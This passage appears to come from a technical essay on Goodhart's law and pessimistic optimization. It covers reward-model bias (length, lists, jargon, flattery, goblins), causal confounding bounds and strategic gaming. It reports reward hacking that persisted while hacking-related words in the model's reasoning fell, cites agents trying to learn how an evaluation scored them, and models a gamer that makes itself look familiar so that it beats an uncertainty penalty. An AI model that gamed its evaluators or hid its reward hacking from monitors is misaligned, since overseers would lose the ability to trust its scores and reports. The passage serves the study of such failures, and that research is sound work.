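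This independence is hard to guarantee. If both anchors are reward models that also score lists too highly, the correction will treat this shared bias as part of the true quality. Afrin and Shihab recommend anchors that work in different ways, such as an exact answer checker and a separate reward model. When they compared two reward models from different families as possible anchors, the scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. At least one of the two must therefore measure quality poorly on open-ended prompts.

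Guaranteeing the correction also takes a lot of data. With 80 pairs of answers, the estimated variance was typically about 0.017, but the margin for sampling error was 0.61. Afrin and Shihab calculate that shrinking the margin to the size of the estimate would take about 100,000 pairs. Even a perfect estimate would only give the typical size of the error, which could help a designer decide how many candidates to search. It wouldn't show which answers are overrated, so it couldn't by itself change the pessimist's choice.

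A designer who knows something about the logic of a task can detect some shared errors without any outside measurement. Gorbett and colleagues ask two models about pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. On three datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false. The contradictions alone were enough to prove that at least 2% to 11% were false. These figures are for the models' written verdicts, corrected for their tendency to say yes. The method can't detect a shared error when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are then consistent.

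*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for statistical patterns that several models' scores have in common. It assumes that the strongest pattern reflects quality and the weaker ones reflect shared biases, such as a preference for long answers. The method reduced errors by up to 26.8% on 12 benchmarks compared with existing ways of combining scores. The assumption is riskier after heavy optimization, because the remaining candidates may differ more in how well they exploit a bias than in how good they are. When the strongest pattern may not reflect quality, *CARE* suggests using a small set of human ratings to identify the pattern that does.

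## Can a lower bound reveal that a proxy does not cause the goal?

A lower bound calculated from past records can't reveal whether a proxy causes the goal, because the records could look the same if the two were only correlated. More records of the same kind reduce the pessimistic optimizer's uncertainty without settling the question, as in the example of the coach's thick-soled shoes.

### Observing and intervening

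Statisticians write P(Y | X = x) for the probability of Y among cases where X happens to equal x, and P(Y | do(X = x)) for the probability of Y if someone sets X to x. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) uses aspirin as an example. We can observe how often people take aspirin when they have a headache, but whether an aspirin would cure the headache is a question about the effect of an intervention. People who have just taken aspirin are more likely than others to have a headache, but handing out aspirin doesn't cause headaches.

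*Causal Models*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains interventions with a gas grill. The gas level and the igniter determine the flame, and the flame cooks the meat. If you see a low flame while the igniter is on, you can infer that the gas is low. But if you force the flame down by some other means, the gas level stays the same and only the meat is affected. Setting a variable cuts it off from its usual causes, and the change affects only what comes later in the causal chain.

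Ordinary records are observations, but an optimizer that edits its options is intervening.

### Three places to intervene

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three kinds of causal Goodhart by where the optimizer intervenes. Suppose a teacher wants pupils to understand the material and measures their understanding by their grades.

- **The metric itself.** The teacher changes the grades. Understanding stays the same, and the grades no longer measure it.
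- **An intermediary.** Pupils who understand the material do better homework, which raises their grades. If the teacher hands out the homework answers, the homework and the grades improve but understanding doesn't.
- **A shared cause.** In the earlier example of two tests, the teacher trains the test-taking skill behind both scores.

Something like the first case happened in a small Google training run. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's report that pressure on a model's written reasoning cut hacking-related words by 61%, while signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%.

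Intervening on a shared cause can help the goal at first, but it causes problems if the optimizer keeps using the metric afterwards. Suppose pupils take two tests, skill has a variance of 1, and each test adds independent noise with a variance of 0.25, so the scores have a correlation of 0.8. If training brings every pupil to the same level of skill, the correlation drops to zero. A pessimistic optimizer that still relies on records from before the training will then choose pupils by one score and predict, with unjustifiably narrow error bars, that they will do well on the other.

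An optimizer that only selects among existing options fails differently when it misunderstands the causes. If it overlooks an intermediary, the link between goal and metric is noisier than it assumes, which makes regressional Goodhart worse. Overlooking an additional cause of the metric has the same effect if that cause varies in the way the optimizer expects noise to vary. If it varies differently, the fitted model is too simple or the relation changes at some point, and the result is extremal Goodhart. If the optimizer overlooks a shared cause, the metric works until the remaining options all have the same value of that cause, because metric and goal are unrelated among those options. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to a change of regime. Pessimism may help with these errors, because many of them appear as scatter in the data or occur at options far from it.

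### A padded answer

Suppose that a chatbot answer's quality is simply its informativeness, which follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Writers with more to say write more, so an answer's length (in suitable units) is its informativeness plus independent noise with a variance of 0.25. If we fit a straight line that predicts quality from length, its slope is 1 / 1.25 = 0.8. Length leaves a variance of 0.2 in quality unexplained, so with n recorded answers the standard error of the slope is

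√(0.2 / (1.25 · n)) = 0.4 / √n

Now a program considers adding one unit of filler to a short answer, which would raise its length from −0.5 to 0.5. Both lengths are common in the records, so there is no extrapolation. The filler contains no information, so the answer gets no better. A pessimist would calculate the following:

| Recorded answers | Standard error of the slope | "Guaranteed" gain at κ = 2 | κ needed to reject the padding | True gain |
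| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.72 | 20 | **0** |
| 10,000 | 0.004 | 0.792 | 200 | **0** |

The farmer who fitted a straight line to corn yields also became more confident with more data, but a few trials at higher doses would have revealed the mistake. Recording longer answers wouldn't reveal the mistake here, because the relation between length and quality is a straight line among unedited answers. The lower bound is also correct when the program chooses between existing answers. If two of them differ in length by one unit, the longer one is better by 0.8 on average.

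No analysis of these records alone can show whether length causes quality. Consider a second world where it does. Lengths follow a bell curve with a variance of 1.25, and quality is 0.8 times length plus independent noise with a variance of 0.2. The joint distribution of length and quality is the same as in the original world, but padding now raises quality by 0.8. A rule that uses only the records must treat the two worlds alike, just as a rule that uses only an ensemble's scores can't separate quality from shared error. To distinguish the worlds, the designer needs other information, such as ratings of deliberately padded answers. Without it, a pessimist could reject the padding only if its uncertainty set contained both worlds.

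A real reward model reads the whole answer, so it can judge informativeness directly to some extent. If it could do this perfectly, length would tell it nothing more and the best slope for length would be zero. But suppose its reading of informativeness contains independent noise with variance s². The best prediction of quality then gives length a slope of

4 / (5 + 1/s²)

which is 0.44 for s² = 0.25 and 0.04 for s² = 0.01. So a reward model that judges content imperfectly should give some credit for length if the aim is to predict the quality of unedited answers. More data of the same kind won't remove that credit, and other reward models with the same limitation will share it. Some training methods try to remove it, including one from Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*.

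Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, also argue that a larger dataset doesn't remove spurious correlations and may make reward hacking worse. For one test, they built such a correlation into preference data. The preferred answer began with "Yes, you are right." in 80% of the pairs, and the rejected answer did in the other 20%. Adding this phrase to a wrong answer doesn't make it right, but under the standard preference model, a reward model that looks only at the phrase would give it a bonus of log 4, about 1.39. With the dataset's 1,727 examples, the standard error would be about 0.06, so a pessimist with κ = 2 would still give the phrase a bonus of 1.27. With 100 times as many examples, the bonus would rise to 1.37.

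### When a familiarity penalty rejects the padding anyway

A penalty for unfamiliar answers may still stop the program if the records include other features. Suppose they include informativeness, and the short answer scores −0.5 on both informativeness and length. After padding, each score is still ordinary, but the gap between them has grown from 0 to 1, which is two standard deviations of the gap. Only about 5% of recorded answers have a gap that large in either direction. A distance-aware penalty could be big enough to make the program reject the padded answer.

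The lower bound would penalize the padded answer because its combination of length and information is rare, not because padding is useless. If the program instead added one unit of information without changing the length, the gap would be just as large in the other direction, so the penalty would be the same even though this edit improves the answer.

Edits can also make an answer look more ordinary. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) had language models rewrite texts to change one attribute, such as whether a film review was positive, and leave everything else alone. GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos as well. A familiarity penalty might therefore be lower for a padded and tidied answer than for the original.

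### Are such errors easy to avoid in AI?

In *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017), Garrabrant couldn't think of a good AI example of causal Goodhart. He wrote that most AI systems don't act in settings where it would be a problem, and can easily avoid it in those where it would. The essay recommends choosing among existing options where possible, and otherwise using statistical methods to check that the proxy causes the goal before intervening on the proxy.

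Best-of-N already follows the first piece of advice, but training is harder to classify. With the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model, ideal training would reweight the answers that the reference model already gives, which amounts to selection. In the padding example, this would improve quality by 0.8 for every unit of added length. But actual training changes the network in small steps, and the network may learn to add filler instead. Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi argue in *On the strength of goodhart's law* that learning without regard to causal structure can separate a proxy from the goal, through a confounder or either of two other structures.

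To find out whether reward models are open to this failure, researchers have to establish that a feature raises the score but not the quality. Comparing the average scores of answers with and without the feature isn't enough. If negative reviews also contain more typos, a reward model that penalizes typos will seem to penalize negativity, and Reber and colleagues point out that even unlimited data won't fix this. Their method rewrites each answer to change the feature, rewrites the result to change it back, and compares the scores of the two rewrites, so that side effects such as corrected typos tend to cancel out. They found that comparing averages overstates how strongly leading reward models respond to length, so some of the reported length bias is probably not real.

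Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used this double rewriting to test five features: length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They made 100 pairs of answers for each feature, had three people judge each pair, and compared the majority view with the preferences of four reward models and three commercial language models. On average, the models disagreed with the majority 39.4% of the time. The features correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and at +0.36 with those of a strong reward model.

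The reward models scored the version with a list higher 89.5% of the time, but people liked lists too, and the models' rankings differed from people's in only about 15% of cases. The models scored the wordier version higher only 60.1% of the time. For jargon and vagueness, the models' rankings differed from people's more than half the time.

Jargon is the clearest case of a feature that accompanies quality without causing it. In a sample of the reward models' training data, when only one of two answers contained jargon, people chose that answer 54.4% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues added jargon to answers and tried to change nothing else. Jargon then correlated less with people's choices than it did in the training data, but the reward models still favoured it. This is good evidence against Garrabrant's view, although the samples were small and covered only single questions in English.

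Much of the other recent evidence is observational. *UNMASK* (2026) searched a benchmark of human preferences for surface features that separate preferred answers from rejected ones. On safety questions, apologetic refusals had 161 times the odds of being preferred, but refusing may well have been the right response. In one of the benchmark's six parts, none of 95 candidate features held up. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) found that standard reward models tended to give longer mathematical solutions lower scores. If this is a bias, it is the opposite of the usual one, so a fixed deduction for length would make it worse. But harder problems may need longer solutions, and the average score at each length doesn't rule this out.

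Image models provide stronger evidence, because researchers can edit one feature of a picture at a time. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) edited 40 attributes of 100 faces to make 16,000 images. In four of the five reward models trained on human preferences, attractiveness correlated most strongly with the score, between 0.49 and 0.68. Two scoring models trained without human preferences didn't show this pattern.

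The bias probably came from the human judgments. Mannering and colleagues asked 47 people to rank faces, telling them that all the pictures were AI-generated although half were real photographs. Even among the real photographs, people ranked faces higher when they found them more attractive, including when the instructions asked only about image quality. As with flattering answers, a lower bound could then be valid for people's preferences but not for quality. Generators trained on these preferences sometimes produced attractive faces even when the prompt asked for unattractive ones.

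OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a reward signal meant to encourage the playful style of ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, the signal scored answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins higher than other answers to the same problem. Playful writing may mention goblins more often, but adding goblins to an answer is a poor way to make it playful. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%, and the mentions spread to answers without the Nerdy setting.

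OpenAI traced the problem by comparing answers with and without the creatures, then removed the reward signal and filtered the training data. The error was fairly easy to correct once OpenAI had found the cause, as Garrabrant might have expected. But OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November and didn't retire the Nerdy personality until March. GPT-5.5 had also started training before anyone found the cause.

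## Can pessimism be widened to cover causal doubt?

A pessimistic optimizer can allow for causal doubt if its uncertainty set contains every causal model that fits the records. In the padded-answer example, using such a set would reduce the guaranteed gain from padding to zero. This is the strongest reply to the claim that pessimism can't handle causal errors, but the set can be too large to show which option is better.

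### The worst case over every hidden factor

Suppose doctors gave drug A to 30% of patients and drug B to the other 70%. On a scale from 0 to 1, outcomes averaged 0.9 for patients on A and 0.6 for patients on B. The doctors may have chosen based on something missing from the records, such as how frail a patient looked. We want to know what would happen if everyone got the same drug.

For drug A, the records show the outcomes of 30% of patients. The other 70% might have done very differently on A, but their outcomes would still have been between 0 and 1. The economist Charles Manski (1990), in *Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects*, gave his name to bounds that fill this gap with the two extremes. *Optimizing Patient Placement in Normal Care Units* (2026) writes them out for outcomes of 0 or 1, and they work the same way for averages:

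lower bound = share who got the drug × their average outcome

upper bound = lower bound + share who did not get the drug

| Drug | Share | Observed average | Lower bound | Upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 30% | **0.9** | 0.27 | **0.97** |
| B | 70% | 0.6 | **0.42** | 0.72 |

The greedy optimizer picks A and the pessimistic one picks B. A million more records of the same kind would not narrow either interval, because each interval's width is the share of patients who got the other drug.

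Either end of such an interval can be the true value. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) describes two environments in which a demonstrator takes action 1 half the time and action 0 otherwise, and the outcome always equals the action. In one environment, the action causes the outcome. In the other, a hidden coin flip determines both. The two environments produce identical records, but forcing action 1 produces an outcome of 1 every time in the first and only half the time in the second. The formulas give bounds of 0.5 and 1 for action 1, which match these two values.

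A lower bound can therefore allow for causal error. If we use the midpoint of each interval as the estimate and half its width as the penalty, the earlier regret guarantee applies. But for two options the widths always add up to 1, and the bounds can never prove that one option is better. In this example, A could be better than B by up to 0.55 or worse by up to 0.45.

The lower bound also favours whatever people did most often. Even if every patient on A had scored a perfect 1, A's lower bound would be only 0.3, and the pessimist would still pick B as long as patients on B averaged more than 0.43.

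*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) compares the highest-lower-bound rule with minimax regret, another cautious rule, which picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Giving everyone A risks a regret of 0.45 and giving everyone B risks 0.55, so minimax regret picks A, the opposite of the highest-lower-bound choice. If the planner can split the patients, minimax regret gives A to 55% and B to 45%, which limits the average regret to about 0.25. Someone who wants to limit regret rather than guarantee a minimum outcome therefore has little reason to follow the pessimist here.

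*Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) extends the worst-case lower bound to sequences of decisions. The method uses an action's recorded results for the cases in which the demonstrator took it. For the remaining cases, it assumes the lowest possible reward followed by the worst next situation. For a single decision with rewards between 0 and 1, this gives the lower bounds in the table.

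One test used the video game Pong. The demonstrator, an expert program, hit the ball toward the centre only when the opponent was stuck in a corner, so a learner that couldn't see the opponent would overestimate the value of centre shots. Ordinary deep Q-learning failed to learn an effective policy from these demonstrations. Across twelve Atari games with hidden confounders, the worst-case method consistently beat ordinary deep Q-learning.

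This result is better than the drug example would suggest. A likely reason, at least in Pong, is that the lower bound favours the demonstrator's usual actions and the demonstrator was very good. The same preference would probably hurt a learner with a poor demonstrator.

Ordinary pessimism doesn't provide this protection. Conservative Q-learning, a standard pessimistic method, gives low values to actions the data don't support. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026), which uses a similar causal bound to guide a robot-like learner, notes that conservative Q-learning can't handle hidden confounders.

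### Limiting the strength of the confounder

For A to be worth only 0.27, every patient who got B would have had to score 0 on A. A designer may be able to rule that out. *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) uses a sensitivity model, which limits how much a hidden factor can change a patient's odds of getting a treatment. The true odds can differ from the odds calculated from the recorded features by at most a factor of Λ (lambda). Λ = 1 means no hidden confounding, and an unlimited Λ gives the worst-case bounds again.

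In the drug example, the recorded odds of getting A are 3 to 7. With Λ = 2, a hidden factor can move a patient's chance of getting A to anywhere between 18% and 46%. Suppose also that each outcome is either 0 or 1. If the patients on B had taken A instead, their failure rate would have been at most Λ times that of the patients on A, and their success rate at least 1/Λ times that of the patients on A. The upper bounds follow in the same way.

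| Λ | Everyone gets A | Everyone gets B | Pessimist picks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 | A |
| 2 | 0.83 to 0.94 | 0.51 to 0.66 | A |
| 5 | 0.62 to 0.96 | 0.46 to 0.70 | A |
| 10 | 0.33 to 0.96 | 0.44 to 0.71 | B |
| No limit | 0.27 to 0.97 | 0.42 to 0.72 | B |

If Λ is below 4, the intervals don't overlap, so A is better in every world the model allows. The pessimist switches to B only when Λ exceeds about 7.5, which would let a hidden factor move a patient's chance of getting A anywhere between 5% and 76%. A designer who can rule out such a strong confounder can safely choose A, even without knowing what the confounder is.

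Kallus and Zhou compare each treatment rule with a baseline, such as the current standard of care, and pick the rule with the best worst-case improvement. They prove that this rule does no worse than the baseline, apart from a sampling error that vanishes as the data grow. The proof assumes that the true treatment probabilities lie within the uncertainty set, and it doesn't limit how far the rule can fall short of the best available one.

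They tested the method on hormone replacement therapy, for which the Women's Health Initiative ran an observational study and a randomized trial in parallel. In the observational study, women on hormones had 40% to 50% less coronary heart disease. In the trial, heart disease rose so much among women on hormones that the researchers stopped their treatment early. One possible explanation is that the women who chose hormones had healthier habits.

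Kallus and Zhou learned treatment rules from 48,458 women in the observational study and evaluated them on 13,594 women in the trial. The outcome was blood pressure plus an artificial benefit from treatment, which they varied. When the benefit was moderate, methods that ignored confounding did worse than treating nobody, while the robust method did better than treating nobody for some values of Λ. When the benefit was large, the robust method treated too few women and did worse than a method that ignored confounding. So pessimism helped when ignoring confounding led to harm, but a designer with only the observational data wouldn't know whether it did.

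The designer also has to choose Λ. Kallus and Zhou suggest leaving out each recorded variable in turn, measuring how much this changes the estimated odds of treatment, and asking whether an unrecorded variable could matter as much. This makes Λ less arbitrary, but the designer still has to judge the influence of something missing from the data. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the choice as unresolved.

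They also argue that Kallus and Zhou's bound is looser than necessary, which makes the resulting rule too cautious. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) makes a similar criticism of earlier robust methods. Both papers derive sharp bounds, the tightest that the assumptions allow.

Even sharp bounds can leave an optimizer with little to recommend. Jin, Xu and colleagues studied 9,223 applicants to a US job-training programme. At Λ = 1, the best rule assigned nearly everyone to training. The rule that maximized the worst-case improvement assigned almost nobody once Λ reached 1.5. The rule that maximized the worst-case outcome itself assigned only about 4.6% of applicants once Λ reached 2.5.

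The programme assigned eligibility at random, so Jin, Xu and colleagues could calibrate Λ. They got 2.5 for the first rule and 4.5 for the second, and at these realistic settings both rules would train hardly anyone. A minimax-regret rule based on the random eligibility would train about 96%.

In their simulations, the true confounding corresponded to a Λ of about 4.5, but the worst-case improvement rule achieved its best average outcome with Λ set to about 2.7. So an uncertainty set large enough for the guarantee can be too large for the best average performance.

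Their other application, which turned out better, was deciding which children to enrol in Head Start, a US preschool programme for low-income families. When they ignored confounding, the resulting rule enrolled nobody. With Λ = 3.6, the rule enrolled a clearly defined disadvantaged group, and it stayed the same for values of Λ from 1.5 to 4. This stability is encouraging, but no randomized trial was available to check whether the rule would help.

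### Training several causal models

*Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding* (Pace, Yèche and colleagues, 2023) avoids choosing Λ by training several models of what the hidden factor might be and penalizing actions whose value differs between the models. The paper calls this difference "delphic" uncertainty, because "delphic" means ambiguous and opaque.

A compatible world, in their terms, specifies how the hidden factor varies, how it influenced the recorded decisions and how it influenced the outcomes. Together these must reproduce the distribution of the records. Here are two compatible worlds for the drug example:

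- There is no hidden factor. A would average 0.9 if everyone took it, and B would average 0.6.
- Doctors gave A to robust patients and B to frail ones. A would average only 0.4 among frail patients, and B would average 0.95 among robust ones. If everyone took A, the average would be 0.55, and if everyone took B, it would be about 0.71.

Pace and colleagues divide the variance of an action's estimated value into three parts:

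total variance = aleatoric + epistemic + delphic

The aleatoric part comes from randomness in the outcomes, and the epistemic part from limited data. Both are averages over the compatible worlds. The delphic part is the variance of the estimated value across those worlds. More data reduces the epistemic part, but the delphic part can remain even with unlimited data and no randomness. If the two worlds above are equally likely, the delphic part is 0.031 for A and 0.003 for B.

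Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Train 10 to 15 world models on the same records, with different assumptions about the hidden factor, such as how many dimensions it has.
2. Estimate the value of each action under the current policy in every world.
3. Calculate the variance of these values across worlds.
4. Subtract a multiple of that variance from the value that conservative Q-learning would otherwise learn, and update the policy.

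In the drug example, the penalized values would be 0.9 minus 0.031 times the multiplier for A, and 0.6 minus 0.003 times the multiplier for B. The optimizer would switch to B only if the multiplier were above about 11. The method therefore replaces the choice of Λ with the choice of a multiplier.

The first experiment simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The recorded treatments came from a near-optimal policy that had access to patients' diabetes status, which was missing from the learner's data. The second experiment used records of more than 33,000 intensive-care stays in Bern. Pace and colleagues removed up to 14 variables, including age and various diagnoses, from the data used for learning, then used those variables to evaluate the learned policies. Scores run from 0 to 100.

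| Method | Sepsis simulation | Bern records, 14 variables hidden | Bern records, none hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delphic penalty | **54.9** | **62.2** | 67.6 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 31.1 | 59.3 | **68.2** |
| Imitating the recorded decisions | 38.5 | 59.6 | 65.4 |

A program that could experiment freely in the sepsis simulation scored 67.8, so the delphic penalty closed nearly two-thirds of the gap between that program and conservative Q-learning. The estimated delphic uncertainty was highest for drugs that raise blood pressure, the only treatment whose effect depended on diabetes. As the theory predicts, it rose with stronger confounding and didn't fall with more data. In the Bern records, the penalty helped when important variables were missing and made no clear difference when none were.

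The form of the penalty strongly affects performance. When Pace and colleagues excluded every action whose delphic uncertainty was above a threshold, the sepsis score fell to 24.6, which is lower than the score for conservative Q-learning with no allowance for confounding.

These results are the best evidence here that pessimism can reduce causal errors in practice, but the method doesn't guarantee a lower bound. Ten or fifteen trained models are a tiny sample of the compatible worlds. Adding more models barely changed the estimated uncertainty in the sepsis simulation, but the models had the same general design, so they could share a mistake that the penalty would miss, as an ensemble of reward models could. Pace and colleagues leave open how best to approximate the full set.

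### An agent that avoids unprecedented events

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) takes the worst case across complete models of the world. Its theoretical agent starts with a prior over a list of world models, each predicting the observations and rewards that follow any sequence of actions. At each step, the agent updates its probabilities and keeps the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a fraction β, such as 95%. It then looks for the policy whose lowest expected reward among those models is highest. Sometimes it lets a mentor, such as a person, decide instead, especially when the mentor seems likely to earn much more reward than the pessimistic policy would guarantee.

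Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, and that the probability of asking the mentor falls to zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent is unlikely ever to cause an event that has never happened before, even if nobody describes the event to the agent in advance.

The proof uses a world model that matches the true world until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. No observation can count against this model relative to the true one before the event happens. As long as it is among the models that the agent keeps, an action that causes the event has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses something else or asks the mentor. The chance that the agent ever causes the event first is at most

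(1 − β) / w

where w is the prior probability of that model. If w is one in a million, getting the chance down to 5% requires a β of 0.99999995.

If a pessimistic agent's mentor is a coach who has never bought thick-soled shoes for the players, the agent probably wouldn't be the first to do so, even if the designer never thought of shoes. None of the other methods offers protection this general. But the agent would be equally reluctant to try a new training method that works. The protection also ends once the coach has bought the shoes. If the agent's reward is measured height, it can then learn, correctly, that shoes increase its reward. The theorem concerns the reward the agent observes, and pessimism about the world doesn't correct a reward that measures the wrong thing.

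The proofs also assume that the true world is on the list, that the rewards the agent observes always exceed some positive minimum, and that the mentor's choices depend only on the history the agent sees. The last assumption rules out a mentor who acts on private information, such as a doctor who notices that a patient looks frail, so the theorem doesn't cover the confounding in the drug example. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that the agent is computationally feasible only for very simple lists of models.

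### Changing the data or the proxy

A randomized trial removes causal doubt instead of allowing for it. If a coin flip decides which drug each patient gets, no hidden factor can influence the choice. With 100 patients per drug and outcomes of 0 or 1, two standard errors are at most 0.1, compared with half-widths of 0.35 and 0.15 for the worst-case intervals. A larger trial would shrink the error further, and the ordinary lower confidence bound would bound the right quantity.

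Worst-case intervals can still help the designer decide what to test. In the drug example, a large trial of A alone might be enough to show which drug is better. If A averaged more than 0.72, it would beat B in every compatible world, and if it averaged less than 0.42, it would lose in every one. An equivalent trial for a chatbot would add filler to randomly chosen answers and have people rate the results. Such tests cost money, and a designer can run them only for interventions that somebody has thought of.

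Developers can also train the reward model to ignore features that don't cause quality. The ideal training data would contain pairs of answers that differ only in the feature, but Wang and colleagues point out that such pairs are hard to make. For example, it isn't clear what the 50-word counterpart of a 100-word answer would be. Their method instead pushes the reward model's scores toward statistical independence from a feature the designer names, such as length. Under their causal assumptions, this independence is necessary but not sufficient for the reward model to ignore length. The assumptions can also fail. In the padded-answer example, informative answers really are longer, so making the score independent of length would remove some of the credit for information.

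*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* trains a model called CausalRM to separate the features that cause quality from those that only accompany it. On mathematics problems, its average score hardly changed with solution length (the standard deviation across length groups was 0.03). It was also less sensitive to flattery than the reward models it was compared with. The length test compared different solutions rather than edited versions of the same one, so CausalRM might still reward padding. But if training does stop the model from rewarding features that don't cause quality, the optimizer no longer needs a penalty large enough to outweigh that reward.

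## Does pessimism hold up against an agent that models the evaluator?

Another agent can change its behavior in response to the optimizer's rule, unlike hidden factors such as a patient's frailty. Pessimism can work against an agent that raises its score and ignores the penalty for uncertainty, but it fails if the agent also makes itself look well understood. A larger penalty then makes matters worse. The designer can do better by working out how much gaming is worthwhile for an agent, but this requires a fair idea of the effort or resources that gaming takes.

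### Three kinds of opponent

A worst-case rule already includes an imaginary opponent. For each option, this opponent picks the worst model in the uncertainty set, but it can't add options, remove them or change what they are worth. If the true model is in the set, the real outcome can't be worse than the one this opponent produces.

Best-of-N can find overrated answers without aiming for them, and it is more likely to find one when there are more candidates. If one answer in a million has a large error that the penalty misses, a search through 1,000 random answers has about a 0.1% chance of including such an answer. Damage from this kind of untargeted search tends to grow slowly, as in the earlier limit proportional to √(log K).

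An agent that knows the rule can look for the one answer in a million that the rule scores wrongly and submit it every time, so the rarity of the error no longer protects the optimizer. AI agents have already tried to learn how an evaluation scored them, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a group that tests AI systems.

Unlike the imaginary opponent, a real agent may do things that no model in the uncertainty set allows for, and it usually wants something other than the worst outcome for the optimizer. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) point out in *Strategic Classification* that zero-sum games model college admissions poorly, because a good student and a good college both benefit from a match. A worst-case rule can therefore guard against harm that nobody wants to cause and still overlook what an agent has a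 reason to do.

### When the rule changes the menu

The regret guarantee still holds if an agent only adds options, as long as the penalty also covers the errors on those options. But the guarantee compares the pessimist's choice only with the best available option, and the pessimistic rule can affect which options are available.

Suppose a coach picks players by a free-throw test that has measured skill accurately so far. While nobody knows about the test, players practise every part of the game, and the best is worth 8 points. Once the coach announces the test, they all spend the summer on free throws, and the best is worth only 6. If the coach still picks the best player available, the regret is zero, but the team is 2 points worse off than under a different rule.

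Stackelberg regret measures this loss by comparing a rule with the best fixed rule, accounting for the response each would provoke. The name comes from Stackelberg games, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other then responds. In the example, the coach's Stackelberg regret is at least 2. The pessimist's proof doesn't limit this regret, because the proof relies on each option having the same value under every rule.

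### Campbell's law and the cobra effect

Manheim and Garrabrant call one form of adversarial Goodhart Campbell's law, after the social scientist Donald Campbell, who wrote that the more people use a social indicator for decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures". Its formal model is the one described earlier, in which the proxy is M = G + X and the agent first filters the states for a high A · X, where X is the proxy's error and A is the agent's own goal.

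For example, suppose G, A and X are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The agent keeps the states where A · X is above 1, about one in ten. The optimizer then picks a state with M = 3.

| States | Average G | Average A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All states | 0 | 0 |
| All states the agent keeps | 0 | 0 |
| States with M = 3, without the agent | **1.5** | 0 |
| States with M = 3 that the agent keeps | 1.2 | **1.2** |

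The agent gains nothing from its filter until the optimizer acts, because half of the states the agent keeps have a low A and a negative X. The optimizer discards nearly all of those states by choosing a high M, and the agent then achieves about as much of its goal as the optimizer does.

A lower confidence bound doesn't help here. The optimizer can't distinguish states with large errors from states with small ones, so it penalizes every state equally and its choice stays the same. The penalty is also too small, because the optimizer's error bars come from records that predate the agent's filter. The agent prefers states with large errors, which raises the standard deviation of X from 1 to about 1.5.

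In the cobra effect, the optimizer gives the agent an incentive to raise the proxy, M. Manheim and Garrabrant model this by adding M to the agent's goal. The agent then changes another cause of M, one that was constant or unobserved when the optimizer studied the relationship. In the cobra story, people breed cobras to collect a reward for dead ones. Before the reward, each dead cobra meant one fewer wild cobra. An official could have collected thousands of records of this and calculated a very small error bar, because none of the records included a bred cobra. A pessimist would be safe only if its uncertainty set included models in which people breed cobras.

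Manheim and Garrabrant also describe a non-causal cobra effect, in which the agent only applies more selection pressure. If a coach pays scouts by the height of their recruits, the scouts may search the world for people like Robert Wadlow. This is ordinary extremal Goodhart, except that another agent does the selecting, and pessimism can help in the same way. The coach could pay the scouts according to a lower bound on each recruit's skill, which would make very unusual recruits less profitable.

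### A gamer who knows about the penalty

Suppose an optimizer has to choose between an honest candidate worth 6 and a gamer worth 3. The table shows two versions of the gamer. One pursues only a high score, and the other also tries to look familiar.

| Candidate | True value | Score | Uncertainty | Lower bound at κ = 1 | Lower bound at κ = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest candidate | 6 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
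| Gamer who pursues only the score | 3 | 8 | 4 | 4 | −4 |
| Gamer who also looks familiar | 3 | 6.5 | 0.5 | **6** | **5** |

A greedy optimizer picks the gamer, which scores 8. A pessimistic optimizer with κ = 1 rejects it because its lower bound is 4 and the alternative's is 5. Any κ above 0.67 leads to the same choice. The gamer's true value is 3, below its lower bound of 4, so the penalty can improve the choice even when the bound is invalid.

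The gamer who also looks familiar beats the honest candidate 6 to 5. Its lead is 0.5 + 0.5κ, which grows as the optimizer becomes more cautious. More caution helps only if the gamer's score still looks more uncertain than the honest candidate's.

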